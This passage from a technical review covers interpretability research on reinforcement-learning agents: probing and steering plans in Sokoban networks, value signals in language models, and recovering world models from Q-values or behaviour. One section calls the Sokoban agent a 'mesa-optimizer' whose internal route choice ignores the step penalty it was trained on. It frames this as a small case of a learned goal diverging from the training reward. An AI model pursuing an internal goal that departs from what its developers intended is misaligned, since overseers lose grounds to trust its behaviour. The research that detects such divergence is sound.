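They also built levels with one box and target at the far end of a corridor and another box next to a target at the entrance. Pushing the nearer box onto its target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor. If the agent searches backward from the far end, it should take longer to discover the problem in longer corridors. It needed no extra steps to solve at least half of the levels when the corridor was 2 squares long, two extra steps at 10 squares and three at 14. In examples with the longest corridors, the decoded route grew back from the far end until it reached the entrance, and then the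 plan for the nearer box changed.

This is good evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, at least in the sense that it drops plans that would fail. The probe doesn't show how it evaluates them.

### Forcing the agent onto a longer route

To find out whether the plan controls the behaviour, Bush and colleagues edited it by shifting activations along probe directions, as Zhang later did with IRIS. Here each possible answer has its own vector, and the researchers add it to the memory at a single square. They designed levels with a short and a long route, either for the agent or for a box. At every step, they added the vector for "never" to the squares of the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent had made the corresponding move. An edit succeeded only if the agent went on to solve the level by the long route. Across 200 levels of each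 type, with five sets of probes, the success rates were:

| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Last | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors, a control that Zhang's test lacked, were about the same size as the probe vectors. Their results for the agent's route varied widely, with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points in the last layer, so some of them must have worked fairly often. This is probably because almost any disturbance along the short route can make the agent avoid it, leaving only the long route. When Bush and colleagues left out the "never" vectors, success fell much more for the agent's route than for the box's. The 98.8 per cent therefore partly measures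 how well the edit blocks a route, and the 80.6 per cent for boxes may be the more impressive result.

Another experiment is harder to explain as disturbance, because the edit improved the agent's performance, which random damage to a network seldom does. In 200 corridor levels of the kind described above, the agent solved none without extra time. The researchers added the vector for stepping into the corridor at its entrance, which is what the plan would contain after a longer search. The agent then solved levels it otherwise failed, and edits to the second layer worked especially well.

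The same three steps gave similar results for a DRC with one layer and nine ticks and for one with nine layers and one tick. They also worked on a ResNet, which has no memory. There, the plan developed from layer to layer instead of from tick to tick. So the finding doesn't depend on the DRC's repeated ticks, although all of these networks keep the layout of the board.

### Reading the plan without probes

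Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a simpler way to read the plan. They studied another DRC with the same three layers and three ticks, trained for 2 billion steps, and looked through all 96 channels by hand. In many of them, a high activation at a square means that a box there will move in the direction that channel represents, such as right or down. Other channels do the same for the agent's own moves or combine several directions. Taufeeque and colleagues call all 59 of these path channels. The other 37 mark targets and other objects, hold the agent's next action, or have no clear meaning.

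Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps and others cover 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. The later push stays in a long-term channel until the first box has passed and then moves to a short-term one.

To test the labels, the researchers erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step but let the network recompute those channels from an observation. This removes a stored plan without completely silencing the channels.

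| Channels erased | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The middle row compares equal numbers of channels, because erasing more channels would normally do more damage. Erasing the path channels still does about four times as much damage. The test measures only memory, though. The channels for the next action are among the 37 others, and although they determine the move, erasing their past does little harm because the network can recompute them at every step.

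The groups are also not sharply separated. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel from objects on the board and future moves. The correlation averaged 66 per cent for the box channels and 48 per cent for those that combine directions, but still 40 per cent for the channels with no label. Some of the unlabelled channels may therefore hold parts of the plan.

### Why editing a channel can work better than editing along a probe

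Taufeeque and colleagues then edited activations in 10,000 recorded situations to make the agent take a different next action. Editing the box channels succeeded in 86.3 per cent of cases, compared with 82.5 per cent for probe directions. Editing the agent channels succeeded in 53.2 per cent, compared with 20.7 per cent for probe directions. The agent channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, but the researchers did not restrict the test to those cases. Editing the channels that hold the next action succeeded about 99 per cent of the time.

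The researchers' explanation is that a probe uses anything that helps it predict. Suppose that channel A drives the agent's move, while channel B rises and falls with A but has no effect on the move. A probe might weight both equally and still predict well, but half of an edit along the probe's direction would then be wasted on B. Editing A alone avoids this.

For boxes, the margins of error of the two success rates overlap, so the advantage is clear only for the agent's moves. The 20.7 per cent does not contradict the 98.8 per cent reported by Bush and colleagues. They edited several squares repeatedly and waited for the agent to finish the level by another route, whereas this test requires one different action at a given moment.

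### How the network builds a path

Since a path channel has a known meaning, the weights that connect path channels can be read as instructions. Suppose that a box stands on square 2 of an open row and the target is on square 6. The box has to move right from squares 2, 3, 4 and 5. In simplified form, the network finds this path as follows:

1. Kernels that process the image activate the "box right" channel near the box, at square 2, and next to the target, at square 5.
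2. A forward kernel copies the activation from 2 to 3, because a box pushed right from 2 arrives at 3.
3. A backward kernel copies the activation from 5 to 4, because a box has to be pushed right from 4 to arrive at 5.
4. The two pieces meet, and the path is complete.

Other kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a path turn a corner. Their weights are smaller, so a path tends to continue straight until something stops it. Walls and targets add negative values that keep the path from running into walls or past targets.

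The same kernels also remove bad paths. If a path growing backward from a target hits a wall, the negative value there spreads back along the path and cancels its last few squares, so that another branch can grow. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in 512 levels by finding planned squares that lost more than half of their activation just after a neighbouring square turned negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the loss in 85.1 per cent of cases in long-term channels and 48.9 per cent in short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to negative values having other uses in the short-term channels.

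One of those uses is choosing between routes. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another, so a slightly stronger direction soon suppresses the rest. The researchers call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. In a level with two equally good routes, "down then right" and "right then down", only one route quickly remained active. After they removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

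This account also explains why the agent could not solve zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15 squares. The activation faded as the path grew. The repair this suggests, multiplying the weights that update the memory by 1.2, let the agent solve such levels up to 25 by 25. Larger factors could help further but could also leave the plan stuck in a loop.

Four more DRCs, trained from different random starting points, developed similar path channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same pattern of suppression between directions. The account still doesn't explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by a single square sometimes changes the plan for no good reason.

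### In what sense the kernels are a transition model

The forward kernel for "box right" encodes part of a transition model, in which a box pushed right from any square ends up one square to the right. The negative values at walls encode that some moves are impossible. The network uses these facts about the environment to compute the consequences of moves it hasn't made.

Values alone couldn't have revealed this, because the Q-values in the first section's four-state environment were the same whether *left* led to A or to B. A kernel that carried activation from S to A in a channel for *left* would distinguish the two cases, because it would connect the action with the state it leads to.

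Most of the transition model has still not been found, however, and Taufeeque and colleagues claim to have identified only some of its components. The kernels move one box at a time, and nobody has shown that the network can produce the complete next board for an arbitrary action, as an explicit world model can. The architecture also makes the movement rules much easier to learn, because a kernel applies the same weights at every square, so the network has to learn "right means one square to the right" only once. The path channels predict what this agent will do in this environment, not what would happen under another policy, except to the extent that the kernels can extend a path the agent would normally ignore.

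### A value that leaves out the cost of a step

Taufeeque and colleagues also compare the activations in the path channels to Q-values. Activation spreads from targets, negative values spread from obstacles, and the network selects the strongest direction at each square, much as DQN selects the action with the highest Q-value. But real Q-values would include the penalty of 0.1 per step used in this agent's training, so a route of 13 squares should be worth about 0.6 less than one of 7, before discounting. The path activations contain no such reduction.

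The agent nevertheless usually takes the shorter route, because paths grow at a limited speed and a short one normally connects first. To test whether length itself matters or only which route is finished first, the researchers wrote two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. With two squares left to fill on each, the network chose the longer route. With three left on the longer route and two on the shorter, it chose the shorter. So the network seems to favour whichever route is finished first, with activation strength deciding a tie.

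The experiment used a single level and a memory state that might never occur in play. The difference is harmless in ordinary levels, because the route that finishes first is usually also the shortest. Taufeeque and colleagues still consider it important. They describe the agent as a "mesa-optimizer", a learned system that pursues a goal by its own internal reasoning. Researchers have long worried that such a system's goal could differ from the reward used to train it, and in this small case the difference can be located in the weights.

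The critic has its own output, separate from the path activations. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that it counts the active squares in the path channels. If so, its estimate could correctly fall as the route gets longer, even though the mechanism that chooses the route does not take length into account. An analyst could check this by adding active squares to a plan and watching the critic's output. In the CoinRun agent of Langosco and colleagues, the actor and critic had also learned different things.

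### Evidence from chess networks

Research on chess networks has found representations of chess concepts and some look-ahead, but has not produced a comparable account of a whole planning procedure. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) studied which chess concepts AlphaZero's network represents. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) found mechanisms that look a few steps ahead but, as Bush and colleagues point out, did not investigate a wider capacity to plan.

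Unlike an agent trained without a world model, AlphaZero searches with the exact rules of chess, so finding a concept in its network doesn't show that the network had to learn those rules itself.

### Estimates of success in language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the state is the text so far and a correct final answer earns a reward of 1, the value of a state is the probability that the model will answer correctly. Several groups have looked for this probability inside language models, including models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

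In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained probes to predict expected reward from a model's hidden states. The probes worked about as well when they could read less than 1 per cent of the numbers in a layer, which the researchers call "value neurons". They then set the top 1 per cent to zero in a version of Qwen-2.5 trained by reinforcement learning. Accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 75.2 to 20.3 per cent, averaged over four layers edited one at a time. Removing random neurons instead left accuracy at 74.6 per cent. Recall of facts, which they tested in one layer, hardly changed.

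The damage shows that these neurons matter for reasoning, but a network can need a neuron for many reasons. The researchers call the evidence preliminary, partly because the selected neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. A more specific test would raise or lower the estimate and check whether the model keeps its current approach or changes it.

The estimates are also not very accurate before the model begins to answer. Xu and colleagues measured how often a question the model would answer correctly received a higher score than one it would get wrong, where chance is 0.5. The value neurons averaged 0.67 across four models and two sets of questions. Scoring by question length alone gave 0.62.

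Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, ran something closer to the more specific test on Qwen3-8B. They used 300 synthetic conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden criterion, such as including a dash, and is told only whether each attempt succeeded. For the first paragraph after the player has discovered the rule, they took the average activation after the point where the text meets the criterion and subtracted the average before it. The difference is a direction in the model's activations, the "value axis".

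On competition maths problems, the model's position along this axis dropped just before it backtracked with a word such as "Wait". Pushing the activations towards high value made backtracking rarer, and pushing them towards low value made it more common. High-value steering also made the model more likely to answer "yes" when asked whether its solution was correct, and less likely to when asked whether it was incorrect, so the effect isn't just a bias towards agreeing.

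The axis may partly measure position, because text that comes after the criterion always comes later in the paragraph. The high accuracy on new criteria doesn't rule this out, since that test also compares earlier and later text. The steering results are harder to explain by position. They show that the axis affects confidence, which isn't necessarily an accurate estimate of success.

Training can shift this confidence for irrelevant reasons. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model to prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit", when choosing from a list. The preferred word then had the highest value of the options in 36.2 per cent of trials, up from 21 per cent. When the researchers told some of these copies to use the preferred word in variable names, they wrote code with fewer comments, as the original model did under high-value steering. A critic with this fault would overrate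 any plan that contained the preferred word.

Neither study shows that reinforcement learning creates these estimates. Xu and colleagues also found value neurons in ordinary instruction-following models. Jiang and colleagues did not systematically compare the stages of training, though they cite Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), who found a related axis that reinforcement learning uses and that also affects confidence and backtracking. Developers can use these estimates without knowing where they come from. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) describes a value estimator that learns from the model's hidden states during reinforcement learning, which removes the need for a separate critic the size of a language model.

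Each of these estimates is a single number, which may show that a model predicts it will fail but not what it predicts will happen. The estimates therefore reveal much less about dynamics than the arrows on a Sokoban board.

### The need to know what to look for

Bush and colleagues found the plan because they correctly guessed what form it took. They used the same method to test another guess, that the agent stores a list of actions such as "left, left, up". They trained probes on a layer's entire memory to predict the action 1 to 10 steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many parameters as the one-square probes but did only slightly better than probes on the observation. They concluded that the agent doesn't plan in this form, though the result rules out only a list that a linear probe can read.

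Researchers can miss an agent's plan if they probe for the wrong concept. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC on a simplified version of Pac-Man and first probed for the agent's direction onto each square, as in Sokoban. They found little, and might have concluded that the agent had no plan if they had stopped there. After some experimentation, they had more success with a version of the concept limited to the next 16 steps, and the decoded squares formed connected paths. But the agent often seemed to plan as far as a particular target, such as a power pill, instead of a fixed number of steps ahead, so they think even the improved concept is only a correlate of what the agent really uses.

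Trying many concepts has the opposite risk, since one of them may score well by chance or because it correlates with something else. Testing the chosen concept on new episodes makes a chance result less likely, and interventions help distinguish the concept from its correlates. The Pac-Man results are preliminary and come from probes alone.

Inspecting the channels by hand requires a less exact guess, but Taufeeque and colleagues still had to recognise a path in them. They had only 96 channels to inspect, each laid out like the board, and already knew from earlier probes that the network stored future moves. Their automatic method for labelling channels in other networks also searches for future moves of boxes and the agent, so it would miss a plan in any other form.

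A robot's control network may have no such spatial map. Bush and colleagues expect that the analyst of such a network would have to probe a whole layer at once, possibly with nonlinear probes, whose high scores are harder to interpret. Methods that recover a model from behaviour alone don't require the analyst to guess how the network stores it, but the analyst still has to choose which states and goals to test.

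## Recovering the transition model from an agent's Q-values

The Bellman equation relates an agent's Q-values, rewards, policy and transition model, so an analyst who has the first three can try to solve for the fourth without knowing how the network stores what it has learned. One set of Q-values often fits many transition models, as in the four-state environment. But developers increasingly train one agent for many goals, each with its own reward function, by giving the network the goal as an extra input. The agent then has a separate set of Q-values for each goal, and each set rules out some of the candidate models.

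### Running Q-learning in reverse

Q-learning takes the environment as given and adjusts the Q-values until the two sides of the Bellman equation agree. P-learning, the method of Letcher and colleagues, takes the Q-values, policy and rewards as given and adjusts a candidate transition model instead. It starts from what it is worth to arrive in state s′ when the goal is g:

M(s′, g) = r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g).

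Here V(s′, g) is the average of the agent's own Q-values in s′, weighted by how often its policy picks each action. The Bellman equation requires Q(s, a, g) to equal the average of M(s′, g) over the possible next states. If the number of states is finite, the values of M form a matrix with a row for each goal and a column for each state, and the equation becomes

M P(s, a) = Q(s, a).

P(s, a) is the list of unknown probabilities, one for each next state, and Q(s, a) is the list of Q-values, one for each goal. Every state and action has its own small system of linear equations. P-learning begins with a guess P₀ and repeats the update

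Pₙ₊₁ = Pₙ − α Mᵀ(M Pₙ − Q),

where α is the step size. The bracket contains the error in each predicted Q-value. If the prediction for a goal is too high, the update takes the most probability from the next states that are worth most under that goal.

In large environments, a neural network represents the candidate model, and each training step works on samples:

1. Pick a state s, an action a and a goal g.
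2. Draw two possible next states from the candidate model, and an action in each from the agent's policy.
3. For each draw, compute δ = r(s′, g) + γQ(s′, a′, g) − Q(s, a, g), which is how much better this outcome is than the agent's Q-value.
4. Lower the probability of the second next state if δ₁δ₂ is positive, and raise it if δ₁δ₂ is negative.

If both draws turn out better than the Q-value, the candidate model is probably too optimistic and the second state is part of the reason, so the model should give that state a lower probability. The two draws must be independent to avoid bias. They are very easy to get because they come from the candidate model, and P-learning never runs the environment.

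### When the Q-values leave the model open

Letcher and colleagues prove that the matrix version converges, for any small enough α, to

P∞ = M⁺Q + (I − M⁺M)P₀.

M⁺ is the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, which gives the smallest solution among those that fit the equations best. If no column of M is a weighted sum of the others (full column rank), the second term is zero and the starting guess doesn't matter. Otherwise, the second term uses the guess to fill in what the Q-values don't determine.

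In the four-state environment with its single goal G, arriving in A or B is worth 0.9, arriving in S is worth 0.81 and arriving in G is worth 1. If P-learning starts by assuming that *left* leads from S to each of the four states with probability 0.25, it predicts a Q-value of 0.9025. The agent's Q-value is 0.9, so the update leaves each probability at about 0.25. If P-learning instead starts by assuming that *left* always leads to B, it predicts exactly 0.9 and the update changes nothing. Both results satisfy the Bellman equation, but both are wrong. An analyst can detect this problem by running P-learning from several starting guesses and checking whether the results agree.

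The first result is also invalid because its four probabilities add up to 0.997. The update doesn't keep the total at 1, and it can even produce negative probabilities. Moving to the nearest valid set of probabilities after every step prevents both problems, while doing so only at the end can give a worse fit.

### A second goal

Now suppose that the agent has also learned a second goal, under which entering A pays 1 and ends the episode, and G is a dead end that pays nothing. Arriving in A is worth 1. From S the agent goes left to A, so V(S) = 1 and arriving in S is worth 0.9. From B it has to go back to S first, so V(B) = 0.9 and arriving in B is worth 0.81. The matrix M is then:

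| | A | B | S | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal G | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Goal A | 1 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 |

The agent's Q-values for *left* in S are 0.9 for goal G and 1 for goal A. Only the column for A contains this pair, so *left* leads to A. The Q-values for *right* are 0.9 and 0.81, which match only B. The swapped model fitted the Q-values for the first goal perfectly, but it doesn't fit the Q-values for both goals.

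This shortcut, called column matching, works if the environment is deterministic, meaning that each action in a state always has the same result. If outcomes may be random, two goals are not enough here. A model in which *right* leads to A 63.9 per cent of the time, to S 19 per cent and to G 17.1 per cent also gives exactly 0.9 and 0.81. A third goal, under which entering B gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, would rule out this model, because the true Q-value of *right* is then 1 but the model gives 0.69.

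### How accurate the Q-values have to be

A real agent's Q-values are approximate. Suppose the agent has learned 0.84 instead of 1 for *left* under goal A. The pair (0.9, 0.84) is 0.16 away from the column for A but only 0.03 from the column for B, so column matching wrongly identifies B as the state that *left* leads to. The agent still behaves correctly, because 0.84 is higher than its Q-value of 0.81 for *right*. The analyst would also have little reason to suspect an error, since the best match is about five times closer than the next best.

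The tolerable error depends on the column separation Δ, the smallest distance between any two columns, measured by adding up their differences over all goals. In this example Δ is 0.18, the distance between B and S. Letcher and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee the right model if the total error for a state and action can reach half of Δ, here 0.09, because two different environments could have produced the same Q-values. The error of 0.16 is above that limit.

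Column matching is guaranteed to work only for smaller errors, because the columns also come from the agent's Q-values and so contain errors. With m actions, it is certain to succeed if the error is below Δ / (2(1 + γm)), which is about 0.03 in the example. (The printed theorem has Δ(1 + γm)/2, which would exceed the limit for any method, but the proof gives the smaller figure.) This bound covers the worst case; if the only error is in the second Q-value for *left*, the match stays correct until that value falls to about 0.905.

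In a stochastic environment, errors in the Q-values cause errors in the recovered probabilities, and nearly dependent columns amplify them. Suppose an analyst knows that *left* leads to A or B but not how often it leads to each. Under goal A, the Q-value is p + 0.81(1 − p), where p is the probability of reaching A. An error of 0.01 in the Q-value changes p by about 5 percentage points, and the learned value of 0.84 gives a p of 16 per cent instead of 100.

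Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2022) ran into the same problem earlier, in *World Value Functions*. They trained an agent to reach every cell of a four-room grid, then solved the Bellman equations for the next cell. Some of the answers were wrong, which they attribute to learned values that were not close to optimal for every goal. They got usable transitions from the same values by considering only neighbouring cells as candidates.

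*Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions* (Adamczyk, 2025) tries to recover the transitions from a single value function in a deterministic environment. The method computes the value the next state must have and looks for a state with that value. If the states are points in a continuous space, the values of any two states must differ by at least L times the distance between them, for some L > 0. The error in the recovered state is then at most (1 + γ)ε / (γL), where ε is the largest error in the values. But the condition on the values can hold only if the states lie along a line or curve. It fails if a state consists of a position and a velocity, for example, because one number cannot distinguish all their combinations.

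### How many goals are enough

For a finite number of states and exact Q-values, Letcher and colleagues prove that these numbers of goals are sufficient:

| Environment | Goals |
|---|---|
| Deterministic | 1 |
| At most N possible next states per action, and the analyst knows which | N − 1 |
| At most N possible next states per action, but the analyst doesn't know which | 2N − 1 |
| Stochastic, with no such restriction | as many as there are states |

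The number of goals is higher in the third row than in the second because two rival models can each involve N different states, so there can be up to 2N states to tell apart. In both rows, the requirement that probabilities add up to 1 replaces one goal.

These results hold for almost every reward function, since rewards drawn at random from a continuous range have zero probability of being an exception. Designers don't draw rewards at random, though. In the deterministic four-state environment, one goal was not enough because a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else gives the same value to states that are equally far from the goal.

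Small random additions to the rewards break such ties. If entering A added 0.05 to the reward under goal G, arriving in A, B, S and G would be worth 0.95, 0.9, 0.855 and 1, and every next state could be identified from one goal. But the column separation would be only 0.045, a quarter of the separation with the second goal, so the Q-values would have to be about four times as accurate.

Q-values for other policies or other discount factors, both of which Adamczyk suggests, can help but cannot always replace extra goals. One unusual policy was enough to expose the swapped model, but Letcher and colleagues prove that in some stochastic environments no number of policies and discount factors is enough. Their construction has three states that the agent can never leave. Suppose that these give rewards of 0, 1 and 2 at every step. An action that always leads to the state with reward 1 then has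 the same Q-value as one that leads to either of the other two with equal probability. This holds for every discount factor, and for every policy because the agent cannot leave the state it reaches. A second goal that rewards only the state that previously gave 1 distinguishes the two models. This is consistent with the finding by Grimm and colleagues that several models can share the value functions of every policy.

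Recovering the transition model is harder in continuous environments. If the environment is deterministic and the agent gets a reward for coming within a set distance of a goal, the guarantee requires goals that cover the whole state space. With smooth, bell-shaped rewards, a finite number of goals can be enough. For stochastic continuous environments, there are guarantees only for agents that follow the same policy whatever the goal.

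### Compatibility with the impossibility proof

Yau and colleagues proved that a finished Q-function does not, in general, reveal which future the agent expects. P-learning is consistent with this proof because it uses information that the analyst in the proof lacks.

In the paper's example, an action that leads to X ties with one that leads to Y, so it is uncertain which action the agent will choose and where each action leads. P-learning receives the policy as an input, so it doesn't have to infer the choice. But X and Y are worth the same, so their columns in M are identical and one goal is not enough to distinguish them. This is one of the exceptions to the theorem that a single goal is enough in a deterministic environment. A second goal that is easier to reach from X than from Y would make the columns different. Once the analyst has both the transition model and the policy, they can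 easily simulate the expected future.

So the impossibility proof still applies to the many agents whose single reward function has ties of this kind, and explaining what they expect still requires a record made during training.

### Three versions of a grid with four rooms

Letcher and colleagues tested the theory in FourRooms, a grid with 68 open cells and four movement actions. They trained the agents with PQN, a method related to DQN, and recovered a transition model from the Q-values. They used only that model to plan a route to a new goal, then ran the plan in the real environment. The new goals also came with unsafe cells that ended the episode without a reward.

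| Version | Training goals | Return on new goals | Extra help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 1 | optimal | a random penalty for each cell, added to the reward |
| Windy: half of all moves veer 90° left or right | 4 | within about 1% of optimal | only the current cell and its four neighbours considered |
| Teleporting: four cells send the agent to a random cell in the opposite room | 20 | within about 0.1% of optimal | none |

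The first two results match the theory, and the last column shows why. The random penalties give every cell a different value, which an ordinary goal would not do, so "one goal" here means one unusually informative reward function. The windy version has five candidate cells, and the theorem for known candidates requires four goals.

The teleporting version did better than the theorem guarantees, since the guarantee requires 68 goals. One likely reason is that the method used in this experiment requires probabilities to be nonnegative, a constraint the theorem doesn't use. In the four-state example, the Q-value of 1 for *left* under goal A is the highest possible, so with this constraint even a stochastic model has to put all its probability on A. Most moves in the teleporting version are also deterministic, so the same reasoning may apply to them.

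However, the planning test is not very demanding for the teleporting cells. For one of the two new goals, all four of those cells are unsafe, so a planner only has to avoid them and doesn't need to predict where they lead.

### A robot arm and a car on a hill

Reacher is a simulated arm with two joints, whose state consists of two angles and two angular velocities. Letcher and colleagues trained agents to move the fingertip to one of four points, far fewer goals than the theory requires for a continuous environment. The learned Q-values were poor, with a normalized mean squared error (NMSE) of 0.57 against the true ones, but the recovered transition model had an NMSE of 0.00012.

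The values can be this inaccurate and still contain such an accurate model, probably in part because the Bellman equation compares the value of one state with the value of the next, so errors that neighbouring states share mostly cancel out. With the discount factor of 0.99 used here, if every value is too high by 0.1, the two sides of the equation differ by only 0.001 (except where the episode ends). The theorems on tolerance assume the worst pattern of errors, but the pattern in a trained network may be much less harmful.

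The low NMSE is also limited evidence of accuracy, because an arm moves only a little in one step. A model that always predicted "no change" would have a low error too, and the candidate model starts out predicting almost that. Planning is a better test, since a model that predicts no change cannot produce a plan. The researchers used the recovered model to plan for three new goals: a point twice as far from the centre as any training goal, a specific pair of joint angles, and a specific pair of angular velocities. The resulting policies were close to optimal for all three, although no training goal had rewarded a velocity.

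They then varied the size of the agent's network, training 42 versions with ten random starts each. Versions that earned higher returns on the training goals also had more accurate recovered models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between return and model error. A larger network can learn more accurate Q-values, which would improve both the agent's behaviour and the model recovered from those values, so the correlation doesn't show that agents perform well because they have a good model. It does suggest that P-learning will reveal little about an agent that performs badly, except that its values are unreliable.

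In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Letcher and colleagues trained one agent to reach four positions and another to reach four velocities. The two recovered models were nearly identical. The NMSE between them was 0.00017, while the NMSE between each model and the real environment was about 0.0072, or 42 times as large. The researchers take this to suggest that agents with very different goals can contain almost the same model.

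That may be true, but the recovery procedure could also have produced the similarity. Both candidate models had the same design and began by predicting almost no change, so they may share errors that have nothing to do with the agents. The accuracy figure does not rule this out. The car's position changes by at most 0.07 per step within a range of 1.8, so predicting no movement would give an NMSE of about 0.006 for position, if the error is divided by the variance of the positions. Running P-learning on an untrained agent would show how much of the agreement comes from the procedure. The planning results are again more convincing, because plans made with the first agent's model also worked for new goals, such as reaching a given speed.

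### Which agents the method suits

P-learning recovered each transition model in less than ten seconds, compared with up to five minutes to train the agent. But it needs the agent's Q-values, the reward function for every goal, and an environment the agent can fully observe. Letcher and colleagues have not tested it on very large finite environments, and they don't offer it as a replacement for training a world model directly.

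These conditions exclude several agents from earlier sections. The Crafter and Sokoban agents' critics estimate only V, and only for a single reward function. The Atari agents trained with DQN have Q-values, but only for one goal each, and their rewards are mostly zero, which makes ties more likely.

With enough goals, almost any set of Q-values, including those of a half-trained agent, will determine a unique best-fitting model. That model may still be wrong, because its resemblance to the environment depends on how accurate the Q-values are. P-learning can't check the model against the environment because it has no access to it.

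## Recovering the transition model from behaviour alone

P-learning needs an agent's Q-values, but many agents don't have them, and some owners keep them private. Actions are easier to observe, but each one carries less information because it shows which option the agent prefers, not by how much. Richens and colleagues make up for this by choosing which goals to give the agent. If the agent can pursue many kinds of multi-step goal, an analyst can set goals that amount to bets on how the environment behaves and compute the transition probabilities from the bets the agent takes.

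Richens and colleagues conclude from their theorem that any sufficiently general agent must have learned the information in a world model, however its designers trained it. By contrast, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent machines can do without internal models because the world is its own best model.

### Goal depth and failure rate

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities and at least two actions, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and doesn't randomise its actions.

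The simplest goal is to reach a given state or take a given action, either now, on the next step or eventually. A sequential goal lists several of these sub-goals in order, and its depth n is the number it lists. A composite goal offers alternatives, and its depth is that of the longest one. For example, a maintenance robot can meet its goal either by repairing a machine through a fixed series of actions or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault.

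The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible policy. An agent has failure rate δ at depth n if, for every goal up to that depth,

P(the agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best policy achieves the goal).

If the best policy achieves a goal 80 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must achieve it at least 60 per cent of the time.

### How a choice reveals a probability

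Suppose that the four-state environment now returns the agent to S after each visit to G, and that *left* has become unreliable. It leads from S to A with probability 0.7 and to B otherwise. To recover the 0.7, the analyst places the agent in A and gives it a goal with two alternatives:

- go *forward* now, then try *left* in S ten times and arrive in A at most k times;
- go *back* now, then try *left* in S ten times and arrive in A more than k times.

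The first action commits the agent to one alternative. After that, skill hardly matters, because the agent can always return to S and has no time limit. The number of arrivals in A depends only on chance and follows a binomial distribution:

| k | Chance of at most k arrivals | Chance of more than k arrivals | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | *back* |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | *back* |
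| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | *forward* |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | *forward* |

The analyst raises k from 0 and notes where the agent switches from *back* to *forward*. The best policy switches at k = 7, which gives an estimate of 7/10 = 0.7. The exact match is luck, since the best policy would switch at k = 7 for any probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. More attempts would narrow this range.

An imperfect agent may take the worse bet if that bet's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the better one. With δ = 0.2, none of the bets in the table are that close, so the estimate is still 0.7. With δ = 0.5, the agent may choose either bet at k = 6 and k = 7, so the estimate could be 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8.

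Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives the whole transition model. The analyst needs only the agent's first action each time and never has to run the environment.

Single attempts would not be enough to recover the transition probabilities. If an agent goes *left* from S when its goal is to reach A on the next step, *left* must be at least as likely as *right* to lead there. But the probabilities could be 0.9 and 0.2, or 0.02 and 0.01. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an agent optimal only for immediate outcomes puts no bound on any transition probability. Such an agent needs only a list of the best action for each goal, not a world model. Repeated attempts let the analyst compare an unknown probability with a known threshold instead of with another unknown.

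### How accurate the recovered model must be

The error in each recovered probability P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Each attempt adds two sub-goals, one for trying the action and one for the result, and the first action adds one more. Ten attempts therefore make a goal of depth 21. For an agent with δ = 0, the bound equals one standard deviation of the share of successful attempts. Some values are:

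| True probability P | Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 101 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 10,001 | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 0 | 0.014 |
| 0.01 | 19,801 | 0 | 0.001 |

The agent in the third row may succeed only a hundredth as often as the best policy. Its choices still determine the probability to within 0.07, because the goals are about 100 times as deep.

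In the fourth row, the possible error is larger than the probability itself. An agent that believes a one-in-a-hundred event is impossible makes the same choices on these 50-attempt goals as an agent that knows the true probability. A warehouse robot could therefore pass this test without learning that it tips over on one ramp crossing in a hundred. This is a serious gap if the method is used for safety, since many accidents are rare events.

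If a transition always or never happens, the bound is zero, because one of the two alternatives is then impossible for every k below the number of attempts. Any agent with δ below 1 has to avoid that alternative.

By the formula, deeper goals can make up for any failure rate δ below 1 if δ stays fixed, but a real agent usually fails more often as its goals get deeper. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that if an agent's action depends only on the present state and the goal, and the agent is not optimal, then for any failure rate below 1, some sufficiently deep goal will make the agent exceed it. If 1 − δ shrinks in proportion to 1/n, deeper goals no longer improve the bound.

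### The experiment

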